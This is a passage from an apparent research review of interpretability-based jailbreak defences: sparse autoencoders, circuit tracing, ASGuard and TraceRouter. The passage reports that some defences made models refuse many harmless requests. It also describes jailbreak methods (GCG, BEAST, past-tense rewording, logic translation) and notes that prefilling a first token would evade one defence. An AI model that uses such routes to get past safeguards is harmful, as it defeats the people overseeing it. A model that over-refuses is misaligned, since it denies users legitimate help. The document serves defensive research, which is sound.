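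A sparse autoencoder can make a model more robust without anyone choosing a feature. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted one into each of six models and replaced the activations there with the autoencoder's reconstruction, discarding whatever it failed to capture. They then attacked the altered models directly, letting GCG use gradients through the autoencoder. GCG's median success rate fell from 55.0% to 19.1%. The median for BEAST, which builds suffixes without gradients, fell from 19.4% to 9.7%.

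Fewer active features gave more protection. On Gemma 2 9B, suffixes optimised against the original model succeeded 21.2% of the time when the autoencoder used about 310 features per token, and 0.9% when it used about 11. Saiyed and colleagues think the compression disrupts the patterns that attackers optimise. They gave attackers more access to the defence than the other studies in this section did, but the protection does not depend on any feature that anyone has interpreted.

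CC-Delta and the method from O'Brien and colleagues both add back the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so compression can't explain their results. If a defence discards this error, researchers would need to check how much protection the autoencoder provides by itself before crediting the features they chose.

### Finding the parts that a jailbreak uses

Another approach is to trace the parts of a model that help a jailbreak succeed. Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, did this for Llama 2 7B with 100 jailbreaks from an improved version of GCG. They put a switch on each of the 1.59 million connections between the model's components, then used gradients to find a small set of connections that reproduced the start of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is". Their defence removes 5% of the connections, about 80,000, while the model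 picks its first token, then restores them for the rest of the answer.

The model refused 80% of the time on 50 test prompts covering various harms, and 48% of the time on another 50 about hacking and stealing. Starting the answer with a random token produced refusals 30% of the time on the first set and 28% on the second. Mehrbod and colleagues report a reduction in attack success of up to 80%, but the comparison with random tokens suggests that any disturbance to the start of the answer would produce much of this reduction.

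The defence was not tested on harmless requests. Without the circuit, the model almost always collapsed to the same output, so it might begin its answers to harmless requests with "I cannot" as well. Some of the refusals were barely coherent, such as "I cannot assist you are you are", and removing the circuit for the whole answer produced nonsense. An attacker who can prefill the first token would avoid the defence.

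The readable part is a diagram of the most important components and the tokens that activate them most strongly, which come from the system prompt, the request and the attack suffix. Mehrbod and colleagues see this as support for the idea that the model is balancing safety against following instructions. That interpretation is reasonable, but they didn't test it. They also didn't try the circuit on other kinds of jailbreak.

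Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, studied a narrower weakness. Some models refuse to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail but answer when asked how people *made* them. For each of four models, Park and colleagues collected requests that the model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense, and others it refused in both. They traced the important connections in each case and looked for attention heads that appeared only when the jailbreak worked. They found 11 in Llama 3.1 8B.

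Switching off the 11 heads lowered the success rate of past-tense attacks from 42% to 29%, while switching off random heads lowered it by only one or two points. The heads therefore contribute to the jailbreak, but they don't account for most of it. Park and colleagues next trained a multiplier for each number that the heads output. If *H* is a head's output and *s* its list of multipliers, the new output is

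$$H' = H \odot s,$$

where ⊙ means multiplying number by number. Each head in this model outputs 128 numbers, so the whole adjustment consists of 1,408 multipliers. It lowered the success rate to 13%, but also cost four points on MMLU.

In the last step, Park and colleagues kept the multipliers fixed while they fine-tuned the model on refusals, then removed the multipliers. This was meant to teach the model to refuse without relying on the vulnerable heads. The attack success rate fell to 8% and the MMLU score returned to its original level. However, the test used rewordings from the same collection of requests as the training, so it doesn't show how well the defence works on new subjects.

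The evidence for what the heads do is mixed. A probe on the best head distinguished past from present tense 76.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but probes on some other heads did worse than guessing. Park and colleagues also argue that the fine-tuning sharpened some tense detectors, because one head's accuracy rose from 71.88% to 73.44%. Those percentages match 46 and 47 correct answers out of 64, so the difference may be a single prompt.

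When they traced the connections again after fine-tuning, 10 of the 11 heads no longer appeared. This is good evidence that the training changed the mechanism behind the jailbreak. But the finished model refuses through some other mechanism that nobody has traced, as is also the case with refusal-feature adversarial training.

The defence built for past-tense attacks also worked against others. On Llama, GCG's success rate fell from 15% to 1%, and that of LogiBreak, which translates requests into formal logic, fell from 30% to 15%. General training in refusal is a likelier explanation than the tense heads, because when Park and colleagues traced those two attacks separately, only one of the six heads they found was also among the tense heads. They report no attack designed to get around the defence.

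### Cutting a path through the layers

In *TraceRouter*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that suppressing individual features fails because harmful information can reach the output by other routes. They therefore try to trace that information from one layer to the next, in both language models and image generators.

TraceRouter first compares attention on sensitive prompts with attention on similar harmless ones, and picks the earliest layer where the difference peaks. A sparse autoencoder at that layer finds features that are more active on the sensitive prompts. TraceRouter then identifies the neurons corresponding to these features, sets those neurons to zero, and records how much every later neuron changes. A later neuron's score is that change multiplied by how often and how strongly the neuron is normally active. The neurons with the highest scores make up the path.

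At each later layer, the method splits the activation into the part on the path, $Z_P$, and the rest, and then adjusts only the first part:

$$\tilde{Z} = (1-\lambda)\,Z_P + Z_{\text{rest}} .$$

Setting λ to 1 removes the path's activations, which fits Shi and colleagues' description of physically severing the path. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, however, they prefer to set λ to 2, which reverses the activations. The blocking rate for sexual images rose from 82.2% to 92.8% with λ at 1, and to 99.2% with λ at 2. So part of the effect comes from pushing the model in the opposite direction, much as with TERM.

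They also argue that the method spares general abilities because the two parts of the activation are orthogonal. But dividing a vector's numbers into two groups always produces orthogonal parts. For example, (3, 4) splits into (3, 0) and (0, 4), which are perpendicular whether or not the two numbers have related functions. The argument holds only if the path has a separate function, which orthogonality alone can't show.

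The experiments are better evidence. In language models, suppressing the whole path protected better than suppressing only the neurons at its start. The other two controls used only image generators. In Stable Diffusion, strengthening the path lowered the rate of blocked images from 82.2% to 72.2%, which Shi and colleagues take as proof that the path carries the harmful content. But suppressing random paths of similar strength lowered the rate further, to 68.7%. The 99.2% result therefore depends on choosing the right neurons, but the strengthening test is much less convincing, since general disruption might produce the same drop.

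For language models, it is hard to identify any part that a person could read. Shi and colleagues show a labelled path for nudity in an image generator, but the later neurons on it have no labels of their own. They describe an autoencoder with 3,072 features, four times the number of values in the activations. That implies 768 values, but Llama 3 8B's activations have 4,096, so the description doesn't seem to fit the language models.

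### Comparing them with circuit breakers

Three of these defences have been compared with circuit breakers on the same models. The figures below for CC-Delta are its safety, IFEval and MMLU scores, in that order. In the limited setting, each measure of ability may fall by at most 10 points.

| Model | CC-Delta, limited | CC-Delta, strongest | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.3 / 56.4 / 55.8 | 99.6 / 25.5 / 51.8 | 83.2 / 46.3 / 56.5 |
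| Gemma 2 9B | 70.5 / 71.9 / 69.6 | 98.9 / 24.3 / 41.5 | 87.4 / 35.0 / 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.1 / 77.7 / 67.4 | 99.3 / 29.4 / 64.4 | 74.3 / 85.3 / 68.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.4 / 72.8 / 73.7 | 99.2 / 30.0 / 73.4 | 86.2 / 77.0 / 73.1 |

The developers conclude that circuit breakers generally do worse than the other methods, but this conclusion depends on fluency scores, which are lowered by the gibberish that circuit breakers are meant to produce. Without those scores, circuit breakers look better than the limited version of CC-Delta on Qwen, and on Llama they look about as safe and do less damage. On the two Gemma models, they are safer but follow instructions less well.

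This comparison is a little unfair to CC-Delta too, because its 10-point limit also applies to fluency, which rules out settings that would garble harmful answers without affecting other abilities. A developer can also adjust CC-Delta's strength without retraining, which is a practical advantage.

The next table shows the percentage of past-tense attacks that succeeded with ASGuard, then the percentage of harmless requests from the hardest part of OR-Bench that the model refused. MMLU scores stayed within 0.2 points of the original in every case.

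| Model | No defence | Circuit breakers | RepBend | ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 / 28.9 | 0 / 84.8 | 11 / 77.9 | 8 / 66.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51 / 12.9 | 47 / 13.1 | 30 / 12.2 | 8 / 70.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 / 70.5 | 36 / 71.1 | 27 / 84.7 | 19 / 88.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28 / 43.5 | 20 / 43.1 | 23 / 42.8 | 9 / 69.2 |

ASGuard stopped more attacks than circuit breakers on three of the four models. It also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests on every model, from 12.9% to 70.5% on Qwen, although Park and colleagues say that it minimises over-refusal. Circuit breakers changed almost nothing on Qwen and Gemma, which suggests that the training itself failed on those two models. Park and colleagues trained the circuit breakers on ordinary chat and 100 past-tense jailbreaks, a much narrower set of harmful text than Zou and colleagues used. Both defences clearly worked only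 on Llama, where circuit breakers stopped every attack but led to even more refusals of harmless requests than ASGuard did.

TraceRouter has the best headline results. Over five kinds of attack, the average success rate on Llama 3 8B was 0.4%, compared with 2.6% for circuit breakers, and on Mistral 7B it was 1.2%, compared with 9.4%. Scores on a multilingual version of MMLU fell by less than a point. But Shi and colleagues don't report those scores for circuit breakers, or how often either defence refuses harmless requests, so the lower success rates could partly reflect a more cautious model. They also don't report testing TraceRouter against attacks designed to evade it, which matters because circuit breakers also had excellent results on fixed attacks before adaptive attackers broke them every time.

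On this evidence, the main shortcoming of defences built from identified parts is that they have been tested less than circuit breakers, and it would be premature to call the two equal. The most informative comparison, CC-Delta's, suggests that they are somewhat weaker on some models when the loss of ability is kept small. Readability may not be the reason, because the defences also differ in training data, settings and whether they change the model's weights.

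One of Park and colleagues' controls comes closer to isolating the benefit of knowing which parts matter. On Llama, they repeated the scaling and fine-tuning with ten heads from outside the traced circuits. Past-tense attacks then succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 8% for ASGuard, but the model refused 89.0% of the hard harmless requests, compared with 66.8% for ASGuard. Finding the right heads didn't make the model harder to jailbreak, but it does seem to have made it refuse fewer harmless requests.
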